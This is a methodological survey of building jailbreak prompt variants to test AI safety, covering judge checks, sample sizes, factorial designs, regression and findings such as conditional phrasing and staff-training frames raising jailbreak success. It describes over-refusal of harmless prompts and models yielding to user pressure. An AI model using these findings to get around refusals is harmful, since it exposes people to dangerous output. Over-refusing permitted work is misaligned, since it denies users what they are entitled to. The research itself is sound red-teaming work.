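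A harm label doesn't show whether a variant has switched from one harm to another, as with the suicide prompt that Peng and colleagues list under identity theft. *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) describes a check that could catch these switches. The researchers spread one of 22 harmful requests through each jailbreak, then asked GPT-4o to pick the closest match from the full list. It was right 86.59% of the time, compared with under 5% for random guessing. The paper gives the sample size as 20, but 86.59% isn't a possible score out of 20. It matches 381 out of 440, which would be the total if each of 20 templates were used with all 22 requests.

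Matching can also fail to catch variants that are no longer harmful, because GPT-4o had to pick something from the list even for those. A variant that asks how staff can recognise a deceptive bank message would still match the request to write one, because nothing else on the list is closer.

The judge's instructions in *DARWIN* (2026) address both problems. The judge receives the original goal and the disguised prompt, and decides whether the prompt still seeks the same objective and the same help. Shared topics or keywords are not enough, and a prompt fails if it asks for prevention, criticism or general discussion instead of the harmful help. The judge must not use the original goal to fill in intent that the prompt lacks, which is an easy mistake when it sees both texts together. Partial or ambiguous cases also fail.

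This strictness probably has a drawback. A well-disguised jailbreak is often ambiguous on a first reading, so discarding every doubtful case may leave a cleaner set of more obvious attacks, which target models are more likely to refuse already. A team with enough reviewer time could have a person check the doubtful variants instead.

Contrast prompts can drift in the opposite direction and become harmful. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) describes a loop that guards against this. A generator rewrites a prompt to make its risky elements more prominent, then passes it to a safety-trained model. If that model answers, the generator tries again with more alarming wording. If the safety-trained model refuses, a more powerful model judges whether the prompt is actually harmful. Harmless prompts enter the set, and harmful ones go back to the generator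 for revision with the judge's feedback. Because the set contains only prompts that the safety-trained model wrongly refused, it is good training material but can't be used to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests in general.

### Reading a sample by hand

A team has to read some of the variants to learn how far it can trust a judge. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 randomly chosen prompts from MoCHA's plain requests and report that this confirmed the generator's precision. These prompts came from the stage before a model rewrote the requests as jailbreaks, so they had less opportunity to drift. Zhou and colleagues also checked every prompt in their two test sets.

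A random sample of 100 prompts can contain no errors even if about 3% of the full set is wrong. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^100, which is about 5% at p = 3%. For MoCHA's 1,821 plain requests, a 3% error rate would mean roughly 55 wrong labels. To lower that 3% to 1% at the same 5% chance, a team would need to check about 300 random prompts and find no errors.

The calculation is also of little use for judging any one part of the data. If 5% of the variants use a story frame, a random sample of 100 will contain about five stories, and the generator could spoil a third of its stories without the team noticing. A team that plans to compare frames or harms therefore has to read a separate sample from each.

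Checking by hand works best when the questions are specific. For *OpenSafeIntent*, annotators answered seven questions about the prompts, including whether each one fitted its intended category. After the team dropped any set that all annotators had rated poor, they accepted all of the harmless and malicious prompts and 97.8% of the ambiguous ones, which could serve either purpose. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between annotators was 1.00 for the harmless and malicious categories and 0.95 for the ambiguous one. It was lowest, at 0.85, on whether a prompt sounded as if a person had written it.

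Relevance and harmfulness also need separate checks, since a query can be on topic but harmless. For *NodeSyn* (2026), a method for writing test queries on subjects such as medical advice and self-harm, people reviewed the queries for relevance, and the researchers separately measured the share considered safe. If a set is small enough, people can read every prompt. For *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), three experts checked each prompt's relevance, safety label and wording over several rounds. They removed ambiguous and mislabelled prompts while trying to keep the difficulty balanced.

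### Matching the difficulty of the seeds

A variant that keeps its seed's intent can still be a poor substitute for it, because the target model may respond to the two differently. For example, if the generator restates the bank-password request more bluntly, the model may refuse every variant even though it answered two of the ten seeds. To check for this, a team can compare the attack success rates of seeds and variants for malicious prompts, and their over-refusal rates (how often the model refuses legitimate requests) for contrast prompts.

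In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) tried to match difficulty when they expanded JailbreakBench, a public test set of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 more pairs, which had to follow the benchmark's ten harm categories and use 12 to 14 words per prompt. Each harmless prompt also had to share sensitive keywords with its harmful counterpart.

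The team found that harmless prompts with openly protective wording, such as requests to explain security measures against an attack, were too easy to identify as safe, and models refused about 0% of them. The instructions therefore banned such phrases and allowed at most four protective or practical pairs out of 200. About 150 had an educational or analytical frame, and at least 22 were creative. With these rules, models refused roughly 18–20% of the harmless prompts, which Dherin and colleagues describe as consistent with the original benchmark.

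By this standard, a request for warning signs to help bank staff recognise a deceptive message is a weak contrast prompt. A guard could learn to allow it because of the protective wording and still block a novelist's request for a scene about the same fraud.

With so few prompts, the refusal rates could differ by a sizeable amount and still count as "consistent". If models refused 19% of both groups and each prompt counted once, the 95% margin of error on the difference between 100 original and 200 new prompts would be about nine percentage points either way. In addition, the rates come from the harmless half of each pair, and equal over-refusal there doesn't guarantee that the new harmful prompts are as hard to refuse as the old ones.

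Variants that match the original benchmark's difficulty can also inherit its doubtful labels. In one original pair, the "harmless" request asks for an email that prompts a user for login credentials, and the harmful one asks for a phishing email. Dherin and colleagues deliberately kept this kind of ambiguity in the new pairs. This makes the test realistic, but a model that refuses to write the login email has not clearly made a mistake.

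Filtering prompts by the target model's answers also changes the set's difficulty. Wei and colleagues dropped every prompt that either model answered without a jailbreak, leaving 317 that both models normally refuse. This set suits a test of jailbreaks, but not an estimate of how often those models answer plain harmful requests.

### Does a more diverse set train a better detector?

Research from 2025 and 2026 offers some evidence that diversity improves safety detection, but the experiments did not vary diversity alone. Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of checking itself in *GRAID*, a study from the bank Capital One. They expanded samples from two public datasets of harmful text, BeaverTails and WildGuard, in two stages. A fine-tuned model first wrote prompts close in meaning to the originals, and a second model then rewrote the enlarged set to vary its style.

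Each rewritten prompt had to pass three checks. Its embedding had to differ enough from the source prompt's, a judge had to confirm that the harm category was unchanged, and the rewrite had to follow at least one of the requested transformations. When a prompt failed, the generator received an explanation and tried again. Most of the prompts that eventually passed did so in the first round.

Rad and colleagues trained two small classifiers to sort prompts into four kinds of harm. They also trained versions on an equal number of unchecked rewrites, a random mix of some that would have passed the check and some that would have failed. The table gives overall F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

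| Test data and classifier | Original data | Plus first stage | Plus checked rewrites | Plus unchecked rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, ModernBERT | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| WildGuard, ModernBERT | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| BeaverTails, RoBERTa | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| WildGuard, RoBERTa | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Checked rewrites outperformed unchecked ones in all four comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.05. Adding unchecked rewrites was better than stopping after the first stage in one comparison, no different in two and worse in one. The paper's significance tests compare the expanded data with the original data, so they don't show whether the smaller gaps between checked and unchecked rewrites could be due to chance.

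The accepted rewrites were also more varied than the source prompts. In the BeaverTails data, the share of two-word sequences that were distinct rose from 0.083 in the source prompts to 0.308 in the accepted rewrites. Accepted rewrites also overlapped less with their sources than rejected ones did, with ROUGE-L scores of 0.46 and 0.63 respectively, partly because one of the checks rejects prompts that resemble their sources too closely. The checks also removed wrong labels, so the classifiers may have improved more because the labels were accurate than because the prompts were varied.

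Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, measured diversity more directly, but in model responses rather than prompts. They added a vector to a model's internal activations to push its answers towards toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy, or unfaithfulness to a source text. They then trained detectors on these answers and tested the detectors on ordinary responses. Their diversity measures included how varied the vocabulary is within a response, how rarely word sequences recur across the set, and how much the set shrinks when compressed, since repetitive text compresses well.

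A stronger push usually made the responses less diverse. The best settings produced better detectors than ordinary prompting did for three of the four faults, but only 41 of the 136 settings beat prompting. The researchers then looked for a measure that could predict the good settings. A score combining the responses' coherence with how well they showed the fault correlated with detector performance at 0.38 for sycophancy and −0.05 for unfaithfulness. Adding the repetition measure raised the correlations to 0.43 and 0.27. The improvement is modest, and each correlation is based on 28 detectors. For unfaithfulness, coherence alone was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.60. Diversity seems worth tracking, but a team that maximised it would risk collecting incoherent text.

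Using several generators is an obvious way to get more variety, but its effect on safety is mixed. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on answers to ordinary questions, written by either one model or several, then sent them jailbreaks. They measured harmful answers, not detection. When small models wrote the training answers, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was riskier if it learned from one source than from several. The single-source version produced 36.3% of the answers that were both harmful and well written, compared with the 25% expected if the four versions tested had produced equal shares. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, mixed sources became riskier as the models writing the answers grew larger. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that several large models may teach conflicting safety habits, but they acknowledge that mixed sources differ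 in style and safety training as well as in diversity.

### When the judge shares the generator's blind spots

Most of these checks use a language model as judge, and a judge may miss the same things as the generator. If both treat a softened request for a bank message as equivalent to the original, the generator will write it and the judge will approve it. The risk is greatest when one model does both jobs, as GPT-3.5 did for Deng and colleagues. Rad and colleagues warn that the quality of their data depends on the abilities and biases of the evaluating model.

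There is little direct evidence about how often this happens with safety labels. In the closest study, Schaffelder and Gatt had Llama models compare pairs of news summaries. On a scale where 0 means no preference, the unmodified 8-billion-parameter model favoured its own summaries by 0.26 and the 70-billion-parameter model by 0.24. Fine-tuning on answers written by people reduced these figures to −0.01 and 0.06. These results are a reason to use a judge from a different model family, although a model that prefers its own summaries may not also overlook drift in its own prompts.

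A second judge helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. Suppose 300 of 6,000 variants have drifted and the first judge misses 20% of them, leaving 60. A second judge with the same miss rate would leave 12 if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but all 60 if it missed the same variants. Those 60 would make up about 1% of the set, and a random sample of 100 would have roughly a one in three chance of containing none of them.

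Teams can test a judge by mixing in variants whose intent they already know, such as harmless prompts that closely resemble the seeds, and counting how many it wrongly approves. This measures the judge's error rate only on the kinds of faults the team thought to plant. To find other faults, the team still needs people to read variants the judge has approved.

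## How can variants show which elements of a prompt raise risk?

An element of a prompt raises risk if including it makes a harmful answer more likely, other things equal. Reported attacks rarely show which elements do this. For example, if both harmful answers to the ten bank-password seeds came from prompts with the staff-training frame, those prompts may also have been longer, politer or more specific than the rest. With variants, a developer can test the frame by writing the same request with and without it, sending both versions to the target model, and comparing how often each draws a harmful answer.

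### Writing each seed with and without the element

The developer first lists the elements to test. For the bank-password seeds, these could be the trainer's role, the stated educational purpose and the demand for a finished text. The generator must be able to add or remove each element without changing the request. "Professional tone" would be a poor choice, because removing it could mean anything from dropping a greeting to rewriting every sentence.

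The generator then writes both versions of every seed, including seeds that never had the element. Target models answer some requests readily and refuse others almost every time, and comparing each seed with itself cancels much of that difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the algebra for comparing two models on the same n questions, and it applies equally to two versions of a prompt. If A and B are the two sets of scores, the variance of the average difference is

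(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)) / n

When the two versions succeed and fail on the same seeds, the covariance, Cov(A, B), is large, which makes the estimate most precise.

The developer also has to decide whether to delete the frame or replace it with neutral text. Deleting it makes the prompt shorter, while neutral text keeps the length but may have an effect of its own. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, shows that the choice of baseline can change a study's conclusions. The study tests whether models are more willing to answer a request after refusing a larger version of it. Its baselines included asking directly and asking after a harmless question on the same topic. The harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points, and using it as the baseline would have changed the conclusion for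 five of them.

The original seeds also need retesting, because reported successes tend to overstate how well a prompt works. Jordan describes the same problem with requests that models sometimes answered and sometimes refused. Compliance was 42.3% when the requests were selected and 23.1% when the models received them again. A developer who compared a seed's reported success with the results of new variants that lack the frame would probably see a drop even if the frame had no effect.

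Because models answer with some randomness, each prompt should go to the target several times. For an average over n prompts with K answers each, Miller splits the variance into two parts:

(Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n

Here x is a prompt's true rate of harmful answers, and E[σ²] is the average chance variation in a single answer. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the E[σ²] term. In Miller's example, where true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the model's sampling temperature to remove the randomness. A prompt that draws a harmful answer 40% of the time could then look completely safe.

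The judge should not see which version produced an answer, because any leniency towards material labelled as training data would hide part of the frame's effect. The developer can avoid this by showing the judge only the answer and the plain request, which is the same for both versions.

### Testing several elements together

A full factorial design, which tests every combination of elements, uses prompts more efficiently than testing one element at a time. Five elements give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so a developer with 960 prompts can use 30 for each. Every element is present in half the prompts and absent from the other half, so the comparison for each element uses all 960. Testing one element at a time would split the same prompts into a baseline group and five other groups of 160 each, and each comparison would use only 320.

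*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (An, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of design. The team combined two system prompts, one favouring truth and the other agreement with the user, with four elements of the user's message: orders to obey, mild insults, approval that depends on compliance, and a demand to accept the user's version of reality. This gave 32 versions of each of roughly 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. The team measured whether six models answered correctly and whether they accepted a wrong answer the user suggested. None of the questions asked for anything harmful, so the results don't measure the risk from malicious prompts, but the same design works if the outcome measured is a harmful answer.

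To find the effect of one element, the analyst switches it on and off while holding the others fixed, then averages the change over all combinations of the others. Survey researchers call this the average marginal component effect (*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, 2026). They use it in conjoint experiments, which ask people which they prefer among profiles with randomly chosen attributes, such as imaginary political candidates.

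An average can hide an interaction, where the effect of one element depends on another. Suppose the bank-password variants gave these harmful-answer rates:

| | No demand for a finished text | Demand for a finished text |
|---|---|---|
| No staff-training frame | 10% | 15% |
| Staff-training frame | 15% | 45% |

The frame adds 5 points without the demand and 30 points with it. Its average effect of 17.5 points matches neither case, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss that the frame and the demand together most need attention.

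Testing every combination of elements soon becomes impractical, since ten elements that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations. Conjoint experiments avoid this by drawing combinations at random. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) describes a survey about candidates for US office with 13 attributes and almost ten million possible profiles. Its 1,583 respondents each compared ten pairs, so they saw fewer than 32,000 profiles in total. Random draws like these can show average effects and interactions between pairs of attributes, but provide little information about any one complete profile. A developer with ten elements could do the same by including a random selection of them in each variant of a seed prompt.

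### Logistic regression and odds ratios

A regression estimates all the effects at once. When the outcome is yes or no, researchers usually use logistic regression, which works with odds. If p is the probability of a harmful answer, the odds are p/(1 − p). A 30% rate gives odds of 0.43 and an 18% rate gives odds of 0.22, so the odds ratio is 1.95.

Logistic regression treats the logarithm of the odds, or logit, as a sum of effects. Apart from a noise term, An and colleagues use this equation for an outcome Z:

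logit Pr(Z = 1) = β₀ + β_S·S + Σ β_k·D_k + Σ β_Sk·S·D_k

S stands for the system prompt, and D₁ to D₄ stand for the four elements of the user's message. Both sums run over these elements. Each β_k is the average effect of one element, and each β_Sk is how much that effect changes with the system prompt.

An and colleagues code an absent element as −1 and a present one as +1, so adding the element raises D_k by two units and the odds ratio is exp(2β_k). For GPT-5, the demand to accept the user's reality had a coefficient β_k of 2.34 on giving in to the wrong answer, which is an odds ratio of about 109. A reader who assumed the more common 0/1 coding would use exp(β_k) and wrongly get about 10.

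The equation also omits interactions between the four user elements, although the design has enough combinations to estimate them. If insults worked only alongside orders to obey, the regression would assign part of the joint effect to each without showing that they depend on each other.

For malicious prompts, the developer can add a term for each seed:

logit Pr(harmful answer) = α_seed + β₁·frame + β₂·text + β₁₂·frame·text

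Here "frame" is 1 when the variant contains the staff-training frame, and "text" is 1 when it demands a finished text. Otherwise, each is 0. The α term captures how readily the target model answers that seed. An and colleagues use a single β₀ for all questions and account for repeated questions when they calculate the standard errors.

Odds ratios from the two kinds of regression aren't directly comparable. Suppose an element doubles the odds for two seeds whose rates without it are 5% and 60%. The rates rise to 9.5% and 75%, so the average goes from 32.5% to 42.3%. The odds ratio between those averages is 1.52, although it is 2 for each seed.

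Seed terms also fail when the target model refuses every variant of a seed or answers all of them. Such a seed has no finite α and has no effect on the estimated odds ratio. This can affect a large share of the data. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol was already at its ceiling on 26 of Jordan's 60 requests when asked directly.

A mixed-effects regression works better, because it assumes that the seeds' α terms come from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a study of jailbreaks across languages and with images, models both prompts and human raters this way. Its Bayesian analysis assumes from the start that log-odds effects beyond ±4 are very unlikely, which stops a few lopsided results from producing enormous odds ratios. A separate regression uses the raters' five-level harm scale, so an extremely harmful answer counts for more than a slightly harmful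 one.

With a bell curve for α, the regression still gives an element the same odds ratio for every seed. If the frame helps some seeds and hinders others, the regression needs a second bell curve, for the frame's effect.

Odds ratios are also hard to use on their own. An odds ratio of 1.95 raises a 2% rate to 3.8% and a 60% rate to about 75%, so a report should give predicted rates as well.

### Why a thousand variants are not a thousand observations

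Variants of one seed tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a developer has k seeds with m variants each, and the outcomes of any two variants of the same seed have a correlation of r. If a single outcome has variance σ², the variance of the overall average is

σ² × (1 + (m − 1)r) / (km)

With independent prompts, it would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative:

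effective sample size = km / (1 + (m − 1)r)

This equals km when r is 0, so every variant counts in full, and k when r is 1, because all variants of a seed then give the same result. Between these extremes, it rises with m but never exceeds k/r. With 20 seeds, 50 variants of each and r = 0.3, the 1,000 variants count as about 64 independent prompts. Adding more variants of the same seeds could not raise that number above 67.

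A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for at least one kind of rewording. Miller analysed results on MGSM, a test with 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. The standard error was 0.86 points when he treated all 2,500 versions as independent and 1.62 when he allowed for their grouping by question. By the formula above, this implies a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for grouping by passage tripled the standard error.

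Jailbreak results can also depend heavily on the prompt. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports a mixed-effects regression of attack success that accounts for the target model, the attack strategy and the type of harm. The standard deviation between prompts was 1.92 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.66 between participants. If a typical prompt succeeded 20% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation more effective would succeed 63% of the time, and a prompt one standard deviation less effective about 4%. These figures come from repeated judgements of the same prompts. Results for variants of a seed may be less closely related, because the variants differ from each other.

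Clustered standard errors correct for the grouping without requiring an estimate of r. Miller gives this formula for an average of n scores:

SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different scores from the same group, and s̄ is the overall average. If variants of a seed tend to fall on the same side of the average, most products are positive and the standard error grows. An and colleagues apply the same idea to their regression, treating each multiple-choice question as a group. This changes the intervals but not the estimated effects.

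Malicious prompts should be grouped by seed, with each seed's variants and all the answers to them in the same group. If three seeds are reworded copies of one forum post, they should also share a group.

### How many seeds does a comparison need?

Suppose the developer writes 25 variants with the staff-training frame and 25 without it for each of 20 seeds, and collects one answer to each. The target model gives harmful answers to 30% of the 500 framed variants and 18% of the 500 unframed ones. If all 1,000 answers were independent, the standard error of the 12-point difference would be

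√(0.30 × 0.70 / 500 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 500) = 2.7 points

This gives a 95% interval of about 7 to 17 points. But the frame may help some seeds much more than others. If its effect varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 15 points, the variance gains a term of 0.15²/20:

√(0.027² + 0.15² / 20) = 4.3 points

The interval widens to about 4 to 20 points. The sum is slightly too high, because the first term already includes some of the differences between seeds. Unlimited variants would remove only the first term, leaving a standard error of 3.4 points.

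The pairing still helps a great deal. If the developer had used 20 seeds for the framed variants and 20 others for the unframed ones, the standard error would have been 7.7 points at a within-seed correlation of 0.3.

A standard deviation of 15 points may be too low. After removing the chance variation in single answers, Jordan found that the variation between requests was 31.2 points on Claude Opus 5, and between 24.6 and 35.5 points on eight of the nine models. Those requests asked for critical opinions about institutions, so malicious prompts could behave differently. The table gives the standard error of the running example for several designs.

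| Seeds | Variants per seed, with / without the frame | Same effect for every seed | Effect varies by 15 points | Effect varies by 31.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 / 25 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 250 / 250 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| 20 | Unlimited | Almost 0 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| 50 | 10 / 10 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 5 / 5 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

Spreading the same 1,000 variants over 50 seeds is about as good as writing unlimited variants of 20 seeds. If the effect varies as much as it did on Opus 5, the developer with 20 seeds can't distinguish a 12-point effect from zero, however many variants the generator writes.

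Jordan's own intervals follow the same pattern. With 60 requests on Opus 5, going from one conversation per condition to ten reduced the margin of error from 12.9 to 8.6 points. With ten conversations per condition, going from 10 requests to 60 reduced it from 19.4 to 8.7 points. Sixty requests with one conversation each therefore gave a more precise estimate than ten requests with ten conversations each, and used 60 conversations per condition instead of 100.

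The developer can calculate in advance how many seeds are needed. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error. With 20 seeds and an effect that varies by 15 points, the smallest effect that meets this threshold is 12 points. To detect a 5-point effect with 25 variants of each version, the developer would need more than 100 seeds.

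With very few seeds, even clustered standard errors are unreliable, much as Bowyer and colleagues found for the usual error bars on small tests. Jordan uses a sign-flip test, which doesn't assume that the differences follow a bell curve. If an element has no effect, each seed's difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test tries every combination of signs and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. With ten seeds there are 1,024 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.002. With five seeds it is 0.0625, so no result can be significant at the 5% level.

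### When the generator changes two things at once

All these calculations assume that the two versions of a prompt differ only in the element being tested, but generators often change other features too. For example, a model that adds a staff-training frame may also make the request politer, longer and more detailed.

Suppose the frame has no effect, but polite prompts draw harmful answers 30% of the time and blunt ones 20%. If the generator makes 80% of the framed variants polite but only 30% of the unframed ones, the framed variants will draw harmful answers 28% of the time and the unframed ones 23%. The 5-point difference will look to the developer like an effect of the frame, but it comes from politeness. Adding variants makes this confounding worse in one respect, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number.

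In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) study this problem in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review to begin with a consonant and change nothing else, but GPT-4o corrected the typos too. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points if one overlooked the corrected typos.

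The researchers correct for this by rewriting the text twice. GPT-4o rewrites the new review to begin with a vowel again, and the researchers compare the two rewrites. Neither has typos and both score −5.6, so the apparent effect disappears. Over the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the comparison between originals and single rewrites became increasingly wrong.

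A developer could use the same method for jailbreaks. For a seed with the frame, the generator would remove it and then restore it, and the developer would compare the version without the frame to the restored one. For a seed without the frame, the generator would add it and then remove it.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives an unbiased estimate under two main conditions, and malicious prompts could violate both. First, the side changes must not depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the element. A safety-trained generator might soften a request more when it adds a deceptive frame than when it removes one. Second, the side changes and the element must have separate, additive effects. Politeness might help a prompt that claims to come from a trainer but make little difference to a blunt demand. The researchers tested the method on reward models and a sentiment classifier,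 so its accuracy for refusals is unknown.

The developer can also stop the generator from changing the request. An and colleagues insert fixed sentences before an unchanged question, and Jordan sends an identical final request in every condition. But a fixed sentence may combine several features. In the wording that An and colleagues print for the reality element, the user tells the model to leave out rules and contrary facts and to treat the user's account as true. Their estimate can't separate the effects of these instructions or show whether another wording would work as well. It is safer to write several wordings of each element and check that the effect appears in most of them.

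### Correcting for many comparisons

If an element has no effect, a test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false alarm. A developer who tests ten such elements independently has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. An and colleagues report two tables with nine coefficients for each of six models and two outcomes, which allows up to 108 tests. Even if none of the factors mattered, about five of these would pass the 5% level by chance, so a coefficient that barely passes is weak evidence.

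Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. Jordan applies it across the nine models.

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) tests whether the wording of a user's request affects the success of attacks hidden in the code that an AI coding agent reads. Compared with the baseline wording, a terse and indirect request had an odds ratio of 0.71 for a successful attack (95% interval 0.51 to 0.98, p = 0.036). The interval excludes 1, the value for no effect. But this is one of three comparisons with the baseline in the same table, and Holm's correction for multiple comparisons would raise the p-value to 0.108, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

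The study's standard errors also account for unequal variances, but not for correlation between runs. If attacks on the same code tend to succeed or fail together, the correct interval could be wider and include 1.

A developer with many candidate elements can instead split the seeds, using one half to find elements that seem to raise risk and the other half to test only those elements. All variants of a seed have to stay in the same half, because otherwise chance patterns in the first half would reappear in the second.

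### From test rates to real traffic

An experiment chooses how often each element appears, so its overall attack success rate is partly the developer's own choice. Suppose prompts with an element draw harmful answers 40% of the time and prompts without it 5%. If a share q of the prompts contain the element, the overall rate is

q × 40% + (1 − q) × 5%

In a balanced experiment, where half the prompts contain the element (q = 50%), 22.5% of the answers are harmful. If only 5% of the malicious prompts in real traffic contain the element, the rate there is 6.75%. The element adds 35 percentage points to the rate of harmful answers in both cases, but it matters less to the developer in real traffic, where prompts with the element produce only 30% of the harmful answers, compared with 89% in the experiment.

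The same method works for several elements. The developer estimates a rate for each combination of elements, multiplies it by the share of real malicious prompts with that combination, and adds the results. The method can't supply a rate for a combination that the experiment didn't include.

When elements interact, their average effects depend on these shares too. In the earlier example, the staff-training frame added 5 points without a demand for a finished text and 30 points with that demand. Its average effect was 17.5 points because half the variants included the demand. If 10% of real malicious prompts include it, the frame's average effect is 7.5 points, and if 90% do, it is 27.5.

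The weighting of attribute values can change a study's conclusion. De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed the survey about US candidates, which had given every attribute value the same probability. For congressional candidates, the original estimated effect of being a woman on support was −0.09 points, or almost nothing. When the researchers weighted the profiles to match the actual members of Congress, Republican women were at a disadvantage and Democratic women were at an advantage. They also found that 88% of the political science articles they reviewed from 2014 to 2018 had used equal probabilities for every attribute.

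Researchers can match a real population in two ways. They can generate variants in realistic proportions from the start, or they can generate them in equal proportions, fit a regression with interactions, and then weight its coefficients to reflect the population. The second approach is less precise but suits a developer who doesn't yet know how common each element is, or who expects this to change. If the developer knows how often each element appears but not which ones appear together, the variants can include each element independently at its real frequency. This gives the right average effects only if no three elements interact.

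The hardest part is finding q, the element's share among malicious prompts. Its share of all traffic may differ, since most requests that mention staff training may be legitimate. The developer needs a random sample of real prompts with reliable labels, and may find only a few malicious ones in it. If the developer knows only that q lies between 2% and 10%, the overall rate in the example could be anywhere from 5.7% to 8.5%, even if the two rates are known exactly.

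Reweighting corrects the mix of elements but not the quality of the variants. People who write jailbreaks may use a staff-training frame more skilfully than a generator does, or test it until it works, in which case 40% would be too low. The developer can check this by sending the target model the real malicious prompts that contain the frame and comparing their success rate with the variants'.

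## Which elements have been found to raise risk?

In controlled experiments, models' responses have varied with a request's grammar, the kind of help it asks for, the earlier conversation and social pressure. Only the experiments on grammar and persuasion sent harmful requests to the target model and measured how often it complied. Several effects also reverse from one model to another.

### Grammatical form

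In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusal depends on a request's grammatical form. They used the 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts of JailbreakBench, all written in the imperative. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrite each one as a statement, a conditional, a phrase built around nouns instead of verbs, and four kinds of question (present, past, future and passive). They checked samples of each form by hand. When Llama produced no valid version in five attempts, sometimes because it refused, they wrote one themselves.

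Sixteen open-weight models each answered every harmful prompt ten times. A prompt counted as successful if WildGuard, a guard model, labelled at least one of the ten answers harmful. Conditional phrasing raised the success rate most on every model, by 15 percentage points (Tulu-3 70B) to 71 points (Apertus 8B) compared with imperative phrasing. Larger models were not consistently safer, and in three of the eight families the increase was greater in the larger model.

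Klerings and colleagues report that the increase is robust on all 16 models, based on intervals computed by resampling the prompts and choosing the worst form again each time. Reporting only the worst of seven forms usually exaggerates an effect, but this can explain little of the increase because the same form was worst on every model.

Counting any success in ten tries makes the increase look larger. If a change of form raised the chance of a harmful answer on a single try from 1% to 10%, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten independent tries would rise from about 10% to 65%. On Gemma-2 2B, a small model the researchers studied more closely, the conditional added 60 percentage points over ten tries but only 24 when the model gave a single answer by always choosing the most likely next word.

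The single-answer results for Gemma-2 2B also show how it treated harmless prompts:

| Form | Harmful prompts answered, of 100 | Harmless prompts refused, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Imperative | 0 | 25 |
| Statement | 2 | 30 |
| Passive question | 10 | 8 |
| Present question | 11 | 16 |
| Future question | 12 | 16 |
| Past question | 17 | 17 |
| Noun phrase | 21 | 13 |
| Conditional | 24 | 8 |

The two forms that drew the fewest harmful answers also drew the most refusals of harmless prompts. Form therefore seems to change how readily this model answers anything that sounds dangerous, whether or not it is. The imperative doesn't provoke refusals by itself. When prompts were in the imperative, three other models refused between 10% and 35% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts but at most 1% of 60 everyday requests.

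Experiments on the models' internal activations support this reading. A simple classifier trained on activations from imperative prompts separated harmful from harmless prompts only about 70% of the time, but it did so in every grammatical form. The researchers also found a feature inside Gemma-2 2B that responds to imperative verbs. Strengthening it made the model refuse all 97 harmful prompts that it had answered in other forms, while strengthening random features made it refuse only 18% of them. Weakening the feature in imperative prompts made the model give harmful answers to only 8 of 100, so grammar is only part of what triggers a refusal.

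Klerings and colleagues trace the problem to training data. In three open collections used to train models after their initial training, between 59% and 87% of user prompts ended in an imperative sentence, depending on the collection and stage. To test the explanation, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three ways and again counted any success in ten tries:

| Safety examples in training | Imperative | Conditional |
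|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% |
| Imperative only | 0% | 85% |
| Mixed forms | 23% | 8% |

Mixed examples nearly removed the weakness to conditionals, but they made the model worse at refusing plain instructions, perhaps because it was trained on fewer safety examples in that form. One-sided safety data can account for only part of the gap between the two forms, because the gap was already 52 points in a model trained without any safety examples (first row).

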